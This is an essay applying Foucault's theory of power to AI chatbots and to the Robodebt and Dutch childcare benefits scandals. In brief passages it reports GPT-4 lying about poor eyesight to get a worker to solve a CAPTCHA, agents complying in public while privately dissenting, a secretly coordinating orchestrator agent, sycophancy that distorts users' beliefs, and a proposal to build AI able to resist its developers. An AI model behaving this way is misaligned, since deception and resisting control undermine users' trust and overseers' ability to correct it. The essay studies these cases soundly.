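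The students enjoyed their apps but felt dependent on them, and feared exclusion if they stopped using them. ChatGPT made schoolwork easy, but one student said that "we're all just getting dumber". They set screen-time limits, overrode them and mostly blamed themselves instead of the apps' design. They also expected AI to make their ambitions pointless, and one eleventh-grader was no longer sure about becoming an architect.

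Siebold and colleagues argue that resignation is a reasonable response to these pressures but also helps sustain them. People who think nothing can change are less likely to alter their habits, demand regulation or imagine alternatives, which benefits the companies even if none of them planned it. This resembles what Freyenhagen calls an effect of domination, because the students see their situation as fixed when it may still be open to change.

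The evidence for the argument is thin. In *KI-Resignation als Zukunftsgefühl* (2025), the same three researchers say they wrote notes from memory after twenty workshops, recording the remarks that struck them as significant, and they do not claim the students were representative. The workshops were about AI, data and power, which may have encouraged gloomy answers. The researchers also didn't compare resigned students with others, so they can't show that resignation makes people resist less.

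The students talked mostly about social media, ChatGPT and jobs, and not all of them saw automated judgement as a threat. One wanted AI to mark exams because they thought it would be fairer and more neutral than a teacher. The English pupils who protested in 2020 were about the same age or slightly older, and had just seen an algorithm override their teachers. A government minister could also reverse the decision they were protesting against.

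## Do language models govern the people who use them?

Rouvroy objects that profiling is done without asking people for their reasons, whereas chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often ask for them. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text before their makers train them to hold a conversation. Suppose Ines wants to write to her brother, who has stopped paying his share of their mother's care. A chatbot may ask what she hopes he will do, suggest a gentler opening, and reply when she asks whether she is being selfish.

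The theory of algorithmic governmentality doesn't fit this exchange well. It describes government that works on fragments of behaviour without addressing anyone, whereas Ines has to put her situation into words and gets an answer that treats her as a person with motives. Parts of the theory still apply, since the answer draws on patterns in the writing of millions of strangers, much like the profiles that Rouvroy places above the level of the individual. Rouvroy also wanted people to explain themselves to one another, and quite possibly no human being will ever read what Ines typed. But "without subject" is the wrong description. Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, argues almost the opposite, that systems like ChatGPT produce new kinds of subject, partly through interfaces that structure what users do.

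### Removing options

A chatbot will probably refuse to tell a user how to get into her brother's email. Companies call the training behind such refusals "alignment" and usually present it as a way of controlling the model. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds this slightly misleading. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he writes that the "real target of LLM-alignment is in fact the end user", because the training stops users from doing things they could otherwise have done. He compares it to a feature of Meta's virtual world Horizon that prevents users from getting close enough to grope one another's avatars, rather than forbidding them to do so.

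Lazar's main example is Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One copy of a model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy ranks each pair of answers against written principles, the "constitution". The developers use these rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the original model to give answers that score well. Claude's first constitution took principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. These principles overlapped and had no order of priority, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that the model, as well as the company, governs its users, because within limits it determines the norms they encounter.

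Anthropic's 2026 constitution does set priorities, so that detail is out of date, but the model still has to judge whether Ines is planning a break-in or trying to find her mother's care bills.

Under Foucault's broad definition of governing, language models plainly govern the people who use them, but so does a lock on a medicine cabinet. Lazar judges such power by whether it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to exercise it, so identifying it isn't enough to condemn it. Few people would object, for example, to a chatbot that won't explain how to build a bomb.

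A refusal also differs from the failed check-in that worried Rouvroy. Ines knows that the chatbot has refused. She can ask why, and she may change the answer by explaining that her brother has given her permission. She can also try a search engine or another company's model, so she has lost the option on only one service. However, she can't change the rule for the next user by winning the argument, as a defendant sometimes can in court. Lazar notes that companies also train models to steer a conversation towards safer ground, which a user may not notice.

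In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) draw on Foucault's claim that power and knowledge sustain each other. They argue that alignment lets a few rich companies decide which views a model repeats and which it suppresses. Public consultation has so far changed little. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model but kept the final decision, and according to Peter and Devlin, only one of the principles the participants voted for went into its later models.

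### A different chatbot for everyone?

If Ines's brother asked the same chatbot for help with the same quarrel, it could use a warm tone with her and a brisk one with him, and offer each phrases that sound like their own. This is closer to Deleuze's modulation, the continuous adjustment he associated with societies of control, than to a rule about what users may do.

Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, describe how such adjustment could work. Designers have long arranged menus and buttons so that people tend to pick the option the designer prefers. A language model can rearrange the options in response to what the user has just said. Chaudhary and Penn call one technique "mirroring and steering". A company trains a model on someone's writing until its suggestions feel like what that person would have said, then uses the suggestions to lead them somewhere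 else.

Much of this concerns what companies could build. Chaudhary and Penn's main example is Cicero, a Meta system that combines a language model with strategic planning and plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. Meta built Cicero to win a board game, so the example does not show that a company steers its customers this way.

They also argue that language models make language and experience more uniform. This is slightly at odds with the idea that everyone gets a different chatbot, but they could both be true if the personalization is superficial and the advice is much the same. Researchers have tested the claim about uniformity more directly.

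In an experiment published in 2023 by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's side as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards that side. Most of them didn't notice the bias.

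In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no AI help. Readers rated the stories by writers who could get five ideas about 8 per cent more novel than those by unaided writers. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another, by roughly a tenth on the researchers' measure. Each writer had a reason to use the ideas, even though they made the collection as a whole less varied.

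A smaller study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He suggests a cause. They had 38 writers produce essays without a model, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. In such training, people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people preferred. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were noticeably more alike, and the writers' own sentences were no less varied. This fits Peter and Devlin's point that training on feedback narrows what a model produces.

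Language models may also pull people's writing towards American styles. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. The AI assistant tended to suggest pizza and Christmas, and the Indian participants' writing became more American.

The experiments used short tasks and models that are now old, and none followed people for months to see whether they began to write or think differently without help. But they assigned the assistance at random or compared the same kind of task with and without it, so the finding that it affected the texts themselves is fairly secure. They are weaker evidence for modulation, because everyone in a given group used the same model with the same settings, which Deleuze would have called a mould.

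### The shepherd

When Ines asks whether she is being selfish, she wants moral guidance as well as help with a letter. Foucault called this kind of guidance pastoral power. He discussed it in his lectures of February 1978 and again the following year in *Omnes et Singulatim* ("all and each"). He contrasted a king, who rules a territory, with a shepherd, who must care for each sheep as well as the whole flock. In the Christian version that interested him, the pastor was responsible for each person's salvation and therefore had to know what went on in each soul. People examined their consciences, confessed what they found and followed the pastor's direction, and obedience became a virtue in itself.

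Confession produces a kind of truth that only the person confessing can supply. La Vie des idées' *Confess and Obey*, an essay on Foucault's 1980 lectures, explains that declaring this truth binds people to it in a way that keeps them obedient. Ines might come to think of herself as the selfish sister partly because she has said so and received a reply.

Several 2026 preprints connect pastoral power with language models, but they mostly apply the concept to the models rather than to their users. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, compares Constitutional AI to confession and obedience, since the model evaluates its own answers against principles and learns to behave as if it wanted to comply. The paper draws on 262 simulations of conversations among groups of AI agents. In one series, agents with the heaviest set of rules complied in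 public while their private monologues expressed conflict about complying.

The experiments varied the agents' instructions, so they don't show what the training does. The heaviest condition also told agents to check every statement against a list of principles, which could be expected to make them write a good deal about whether they were complying. A companion paper by the same author, also called *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. Adding more agents with safety instructions reduced a measure of harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese, and the Japanese result did not hold across models. The companion paper interprets alignment as a security apparatus, Foucault's term for managing a distribution of outcomes, rather than as pastoral power. If the same kind of data fits either concept, it isn't a strong test of either.

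*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) uses pastoral power to interpret an agent that secretly coordinated other agents, spoke less in public and retreated into private monologue. The coordinator and the agents it coordinated were all models. None of the three preprints shows whether Ines is subject to pastoral power.

A little evidence does concern users. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) links religiosity to seeking moral advice from AI, partly because religious people were more inclined to see AI as a moral authority. But people can seek advice without obeying it, so researchers have to look at conversations to find out how far people defer.

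### Who's in charge?

The largest study of this question, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values.

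Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade him that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above the environment, even though he doesn't really believe they matter more. Or he might value the forest but send the planners an AI-written comment that fails to say so. Simply deferring to someone, or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count under this definition.

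A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable model rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the rating was moderate if a user asked the assistant to judge whether they were a good person, and severe if they told it that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

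Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might severely distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Severe potential for users to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions was rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

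About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software. Some people had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked it who was right in a quarrel and accepted its answer. Ines's letter to her brother falls under relationships, one of the riskier subjects, but asking for a draft and then rewriting it would probably have little such potential.

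The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, saying "It wasn't me", according to one summary. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but someone whose values have shifted may not notice, or may never return to tell the chatbot.

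These figures are rough, and the researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. Figures for rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 4,000 as severely distorting, such errors would account for about a third of the reported cases. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, and all the conversations came from one company's customers.

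In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those the study flagged as having moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of regretting what they had done. The proportion of flagged conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed as well as the models.

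Some of these people treated the assistant as a pastor. They called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. But a pastor is supposed to correct people, and Claude most often risked distorting reality by agreeing with them. In these conversations the user often supplied a belief, sought approval for it and then built on the approval. Some users did obey the assistant, but it is sometimes hard to tell whether the assistant or the user was leading.

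The pastoral comparison works better at the level of the company. Anthropic's researchers can learn the rate of distress among all users, by subject and by month, and the company can then change how Claude responds to each user. This combines the pastor's care for all and each with the kind of statistics used by the smallpox doctors Foucault describes. It may well be good for users, but they have no part in deciding what counts as too much dependence.

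Foucault would probably have doubted the study's definition, which assumes that people discover values of their own and that an assistant can lead them away from those values. He denied that there was a true self to discover, and thought that people form themselves through practices their society provides. On his view, asking a chatbot for advice is no less authentic than asking a priest. He would have asked whether Ines can still disagree, change the terms or stop. In the study, users who asked for moral verdicts rarely pushed back, and those who asked for scripts did so somewhat more often. This only partly answers his question, because users who have stopped arguing may be content or may no longer see that they can argue.

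Sharma and colleagues also relate their findings to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society as AI replaces them. Their data can't test this hypothesis because they concern individual conversations.

### Does training discipline the model?

Developers often describe alignment in terms that suggest a school. They set a model exercises, rank its answers and correct it until it behaves as intended. D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, takes the resemblance seriously and asks whether this training makes the model a subject in Foucault's sense.

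D'Amato describes three stages in the training of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It learned the patterns of language from a huge body of text. Then it learned to converse from sample dialogues written by people, and finally from people's rankings of its answers. D'Amato calls the last two stages normation because they instil a standard that the developers chose beforehand. The term fits well. Amsterdam had done something similar when it adjusted its welfare model to meet a standard of fairness, but a chatbot's training is much closer to the drill and examinations of the École Militaire.

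D'Amato thinks this still doesn't produce a subject. Foucault's subjects speak and act, but they also resist the power that forms them and work on themselves. ChatGPT speaks, and it could act if someone connected it to other software. D'Amato argues that it can't resist, because it is bound to the patterns and values it has learned, and that it can't remake itself, because those are fixed. Its developers also trained it to deny having subjective experiences. D'Amato contrasts this with the discipline that, in Foucault's account, gave prisoners and pupils a "soul".

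In this argument, current systems mainly lack reflexivity, the ability to question one's own knowledge and attitudes and to change in response. D'Amato's example comes from a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023. GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. ChatGPT, however, described lying to such a worker as "generally unethical". D'Amato calls the mismatch "artificial hypocrisy". A reflexive subject could notice the contradiction between its actions and its words and change one or the other.

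D'Amato was writing about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models can reason before answering and find mistakes in their own drafts, so the statement that reflexive language models "have yet to be invented" now needs qualifying. But correcting a draft to meet a norm is different from revising the norm. A pupil can fix her spelling without questioning whether spelling matters as much as her teacher thinks. A chatbot may argue against its developers' rules in one conversation, but this won't affect the next conversation unless the developers retrain it or let it keep some record.

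If D'Amato is right that the model can't resist, "discipline" describes only the techniques of training. Foucault held that power exists only over those who could act otherwise, so he might have seen no power relation between the developers and the model. Training would then be an exercise of power over the users instead, as Lazar says.

The Panopticon would be a useful comparison only if models changed their behaviour because they might be watched. The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found only a weak link between a model's internal signs of recognizing a test and whether it says it recognizes one.

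In *The Subject of AI*, Black and Johanssen (2025) use psychoanalytic theory to argue that ChatGPT is a product of its relations with developers and users, not an independent, almost human agent. This view makes it easier to consider the company's role when a chatbot gives bad advice.

D'Amato would prefer to build the missing subject, and proposes systems with a body they have reason to protect, a restless interest in the world, imagination and reflexivity. Such systems could negotiate norms with people and take responsibility for what they do, which an instrument can't. D'Amato accepts that this means building AI that can resist, and admits there is no proof that it would agree with humans on matters of life and death. D'Amato offers the reassurance that people can keep disciplining such systems for as long as they need to. But Foucault's examples of resistance, from deserting soldiers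 to disobedient monks, mostly concern people whose superiors had also expected to keep them under discipline.

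## Can there be power with nobody in charge?

Foucault's best-known claim about anonymous power is that power relations are "intentional and nonsubjective". He makes it in *Method*, a chapter of the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976). He means that people who exercise power have aims, but no person or group chose or directs the overall effect. Power is agentless in this sense. Foucault had in mind patterns such as the way a whole society manages sexuality, which are much wider than a chatbot refusing a request. The chatbot's user can at least name the company that trained it.

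### How Foucault argues for it

Foucault argues that power exists in unequal relations, in families and workplaces as well as governments, and that people exercise it from countless points at once. He denies that it is something they acquire, hold or lose. He also holds that they always exercise it with some calculation. A foreman who docks a worker's pay for lateness wants punctual workers, and will probably say so. Foucault thinks tactics are often quite explicit at this level, and calls this "the local cynicism of power".

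Foucault writes that the tactics then attract and spread one another, find support in conditions elsewhere and end by forming comprehensive systems. A strategy that covers a whole society needs particular relationships to support it, and those relationships work as they do partly because of the wider strategy. He calls this double conditioning. His example is the family, which could support much larger projects, such as controlling the birth rate or bringing sex under medical supervision, because it had its own separate organization. He doesn't see the father as a miniature king or the state as an enlarged family.

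The last premise is that nobody planned the result. Foucault tells readers not to look for "the headquarters that presides over its rationality". In his view, neither the governing caste, nor the groups that control the state, nor the people who make the most important economic decisions direct the entire network. An observer can make out the network's logic and aims, but often no one invented them and few people have stated them.

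The argument depends on two meanings of "aim". The foreman has an aim in the ordinary sense, since he wants something and acts to get it. A system has an aim only in the sense that its parts contribute to some result, and an accidental result can look like a purpose. In *Against power?*, Tiisala (2024) treats relations between individuals as intentional in the ordinary sense, and a strategy as having a definite direction but no single author. On this reading, the people whose actions make up a strategy may not understand it. Prisoners demanding better conditions in 1970s France, and people resisting homophobia at the same time, typically didn't know that they were opposing the same system for normalizing individuals. Separating the two levels makes the claim coherent, but it doesn't explain where a strategy's direction comes from.

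The claim that nobody is in charge also applies only to the whole network of power in a society. Somebody may still direct a prison, a company or a welfare programme within it.

### What connects the tactics to the strategy?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (2012), in *Foucault on freedom and truth*, first published in 1984, argued that Foucault had no right to speak of strategies without explaining how they arise. Taylor allows that some patterns are unplanned. Markets, for example, produce prices that no trader intended, and economists can explain how. Taylor asks for a similar explanation of how Foucault's strategies relate to what people were consciously doing. Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, defends Foucault on other points but confirms that Taylor accepts that power needs no conscious intention behind it.

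In a conversation reprinted in *Power/Knowledge*, Catherine Millot had asked Foucault much the same question, how one could conceive of a strategy without a subject. He answered with the example of Mulhouse, an industrial town in eastern France. From about 1825 to 1830, employers there and in the north wanted to stop workers from moving on. They pressed them to marry, built housing for them, and demanded rent in advance while paying wages only at the end of the month. They also set up savings banks and had grocers and wine merchants act on their behalf. Philanthropists began to talk about improving the morals of the working class, and societies formed to promote this. Parliament took up schooling, while employers' unions and chambers of commerce adjusted the local schemes. Together these measures formed a coherent strategy, but Foucault could not identify anyone who had conceived it.

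Foucault said that it succeeded because it met an urgent need to control a shifting workforce. Taylor's objection applies here, because a need doesn't bring about what would satisfy it. Someone still has to show how the employers' need led to the measures that met it. Another questioner, Alain Grosrichard, asked whether the model was Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees*, the eighteenth-century satire in which private vices make a society prosper. Foucault replied that he "wouldn't exactly say that" and moved on to a different example.

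Two mechanisms can make an outcome look planned when nobody planned it, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. In a country with 50 job centres, each centre chooses the hour at which claimants must report. After five years, nearly all of them require people to come at eight in the morning. Parents who have to take children to school miss their appointments and lose their benefits. To an outsider, the government seems to have a policy of pushing parents off welfare.

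The pattern could be an unintended consequence. Perhaps the staff in each office start early because they like to finish early, and the harm to parents is a side effect. This explains how separate decisions can produce a pattern nobody intended. It doesn't explain why the pattern should serve anyone's interests, and on this account any money it saves the ministry is a coincidence.

Selection is another possible explanation. Suppose the offices begin with different hours, and the ministry publishes a table ranking them by cost. Offices that open at eight strike more people off and rise in the table, and managers of lower-ranked offices copy them without asking why they are cheap. The saving then helps to explain why the practice spread, even though nobody set out to exclude parents. This explanation works only if practices vary at first, their effects influence which ones survive, and people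 copy or keep the survivors. An investigator could test it by checking what happens when early appointments stop saving money. Offices should gradually drop them if selection is the cause, but keep them if the cause is that staff like to go home early.

Mulhouse could well be a case of selection, because employers tried several tactics and their associations adjusted and spread them. But Foucault doesn't compare the schemes that spread with those that employers abandoned, so he hasn't shown that it was.

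His account of the prison comes closer. Prisons, he says in the same conversation, concentrated offenders and turned them into a professional criminal milieu, which nobody had foreseen. From about the 1830s other people found uses for this milieu, such as making money from organized prostitution. The consequence was unintended, but someone then had a reason to keep it. This answers Taylor in outline, but it also limits how long the pattern can have no author. If the minister in the job-centre example reads a report about the parents and keeps the ranking anyway, the minister has decided to accept the exclusion.

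### When is power wrong?

Explaining how a strategy arises doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. In *Foucault on Modern Power*, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1981) argues that Foucault can't justify such a judgement. She admires his descriptions of power, and thinks they show why a politics aimed only at the state will miss much of the power in everyday life. But to write them, he set aside the usual question of whether power is legitimate. He then called for resistance to domination, and Fraser asks, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?"

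Foucault sometimes answered that his language was military, not moral. Fraser replies that a military analyst can normally say who is fighting whom, whereas Foucault denies that power belongs to one side. She adds that describing a battle doesn't give anyone a reason to join it. She suspects that readers who recoil from the disciplinary society do so because they believe that people have dignity and should not be treated purely as means, the kind of liberal principle Foucault claimed to have dropped. She also thinks that he puts "too many different sorts of things" under the word power. A rule about what counts as evidence in a science constrains people, as does forcing a prisoner to confess, but only the prisoner has an obvious complaint.

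Freyenhagen replies that Foucault stated his standard openly. In the January 1984 interview, Foucault said that people should try to conduct power relations "with a minimum of domination". By domination he meant power relations that have become fixed. Freyenhagen argues that critics overlooked this standard because they were looking for a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation. A person can reasonably treat domination as an evil to reduce without having a theory of the good society.

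This answers the charge that Foucault had no standard at all. It helps less with Fraser's request for a way to tell acceptable power from unacceptable power. A welfare office that sends someone a false bill has wronged them even if the relation is still open to change because they can appeal and win next month. Most people would explain that wrong by saying that the office had no right to the money and should have had to prove the debt. These are liberal principles about law and evidence, and nothing in Foucault's account of power replaces them.

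### Agents and owners

Other critics doubt that power can exist without someone exercising it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can work by shaping what people want, so that no open conflict occurs. This brings him close to Foucault, but Lukes ties power to agents and their responsibility. In his view, a person who exercises power over others could have acted differently. If a social structure left nobody any choice, he would attribute the outcome to structure rather than power.

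On this view, ignorance doesn't always excuse people. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over the public even if its managers don't know about the danger, as long as they could have found out. Tobacco companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. This test works well for public officials, because working out the effects of a policy is a large part of their job.

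*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) also ties power to agents but does not make responsibility a condition. Social structures can give some people power over others, "but all power is ultimately exercised by agents". Roughly, one agent has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could do otherwise and isn't under someone else's effective control. The agent need not be a moral agent, so the definition leaves room for AI systems to hold power themselves. Lazar admits that he can't settle the decades-old question of whether structures have power, and adopts the definition that suits his purpose.

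This dispute is partly about words. A Foucauldian can say that the foreman and the father are agents who could act otherwise, because Foucault thought power existed only among people with some freedom. Foucault and Lazar disagree about the pattern as a whole, which Foucault calls a strategy of power and Lazar would call the effect of a structure. A critic can object to the pattern and try to change it under either description. Lukes's question of whether anyone could have known and acted matters more than the label, and only evidence about a particular case can answer it.

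Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is the most widely read book to name people in charge. It describes companies that record what people do online, use the records to predict their behaviour and sell the predictions to advertisers. She attributes this business to the decisions of Google's leaders, who developed it in the early 2000s under pressure from investors after the dotcom crash, rather than to digital technology alone. Other firms copied them, and the owners made enormous profits.

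Lazar gives a narrower example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided that contact-tracing apps on their phones would keep records of people's contacts on each device, not in a central database. This protected privacy but meant that health authorities couldn't combine the apps with manual tracing. The trade-off may have been good, but two companies decided it for most of the world's smartphone users.

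Foucault could accept nearly all of this, since he never denied that people scheme or profit. In the Mulhouse discussion, he says that a ruling class uses premeditated tactics, and that the larger strategy also helps make it the ruling class. The best reply to Zuboff is that profiting from a system is different from controlling it. A manager who gave up targeted advertising might lose customers to a rival and then lose the job. This is selection again, and it limits what any one firm can change. But it is a weak excuse for Mark Zuckerberg, whom other shareholders can't remove because he controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

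### Three meanings of "nobody in charge"

People who say that nobody was in charge may mean that nobody intended the result, that nobody could have stopped it, or that nobody was held responsible. These claims are independent. No driver intends a traffic jam, but the city might have prevented it by setting the traffic lights differently. If a building inspector takes a bribe to approve an unsafe tower and it collapses, he knew what he was doing and could have refused, even if no court ever convicts him.

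A pattern that nobody chose can count as agentless power even if somebody knew about it and could have ended it, but in that case the label soon becomes misleading. Two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, show why it matters whether the claim is that nobody chose the pattern or that nobody was in a position to end it. Journalists and academics have often presented both scandals as cases of machines running out of control.

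### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on what they earned in it. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual pay figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person failed to clear up the difference, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

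Suppose a seaside café employs Sam all year. He earns A$2,000 a fortnight during the busy half of the year and nothing during the other half, when he claims an allowance of A$600 a fortnight. He reports every amount correctly. The software averages his annual pay of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the allowance falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that he was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no work. It sends him a bill for A$5,525, although he owes nothing.

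Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly varies, and many people claim benefits because their income varies. The department had used averaging before, but staff had usually looked into discrepancies themselves. Now the person receiving the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The department did about 20,000 reviews a year under the old system, and at its peak Robodebt started that many in a week.

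In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, based on averaging, was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It also found in the files that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Early in 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan might need new legislation. But the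 proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed.

The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask the obvious question about why the advice had changed. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

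The government had several chances to stop. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the case never reached a higher court whose decision would have applied to everyone. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the government draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but officials left it as a draft. The government ended the practice in November 2019, soon after the solicitor-general gave the same opinion.

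In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalize those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them, and in February 2025 the commission reversed its decision. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

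The evidence suggests that officials wanted savings and chose averaging to get them. It gives little sign that anyone wanted to bill people who owed nothing, so in a narrow sense nobody intended the false debts. But the error follows from simple arithmetic, and some of those involved had received legal advice. By Lukes's test they exercised power, since they could have known and acted. Foucault's "local cynicism" fits Robodebt better than his "anonymous" strategies do.

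### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents pay part of their childcare costs themselves and receive a benefit towards the rest. The benefit is paid in advance, based on an estimate of their income and costs, and they settle up with the tax authority later. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications with a risk model that learned from earlier correct and incorrect claims, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. The model resembled Rotterdam's in this respect, although it ranked benefit claims rather than people already on welfare.

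The rule for recovering money did much more damage than a check alone could have. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state advances €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000, but they have proof of paying only €1,700. The tax authority decided that parents who could not show they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit, so this family would have had to repay all €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit slightly. If officials also decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, the authority refused them a manageable repayment plan. Families lost their savings, and some lost their homes.

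The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. In the best-known case, CAF 11, an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the agency, with little attempt to find out what each family had done. A committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner later called the tax authority's approach "institutional bias". By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider scandal.

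*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed nearly everyone involved. Parliament had passed a harsh law and, after a fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013, demanded tougher action. Ministers had pressed for results, and tax officials had treated whole groups as suspects. The administrative courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), also faulted all three branches of government.

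This is much closer to what Foucault described. No inquiry found that anyone had planned to ruin thousands of innocent families. Members of parliament wanted to look firm on fraud, officials wanted to meet their targets, and judges wanted to apply the statute as they thought parliament had meant it. Each group could also cite another for support, as the tax authority did with the court rulings and the judges did with the law. This fits Foucault's idea of double conditioning, because no group could have kept the rule going for so long without the others.

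But several people could have stopped it. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, decided that the tax authority could reduce a benefit proportionately after all. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant text, so the judges could have read it that way earlier. In 2021 they acknowledged that they had held to the strict reading for too long. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote in March 2017 that it had acted reprehensibly in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

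In January 2021, Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal, and the Public Prosecution Service decided not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. A year later, Rutte was leading a new government. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, but this in effect moved money from one part of the state to another.

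| Claim | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended the result | True only in a narrow sense: officials chose averaging despite legal warnings, but probably did not want false debts | Largely true of the harm as a whole, though officials deliberately stopped payments and demanded full repayment |
| Nobody could have stopped it | False: ministers could have ended averaging at any time | False: parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the highest court each could have ended or softened the rule |
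| Nobody was held responsible | Partly true: inquiries named officials, but the main cost fell on the public purse | Mostly true of individuals: a government resigned, but prosecutors opened no criminal investigation |

### When responsibility is spread out

Spreading power among many people can make them feel that the outcome is out of their hands. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The Dutch case suggests that people can be wrong to feel powerless. Four bodies could each have softened the rule without the others' agreement, so more people could have prevented the harm than if a single minister had held all the power. But each body had a reason to think that the matter was somebody else's responsibility.

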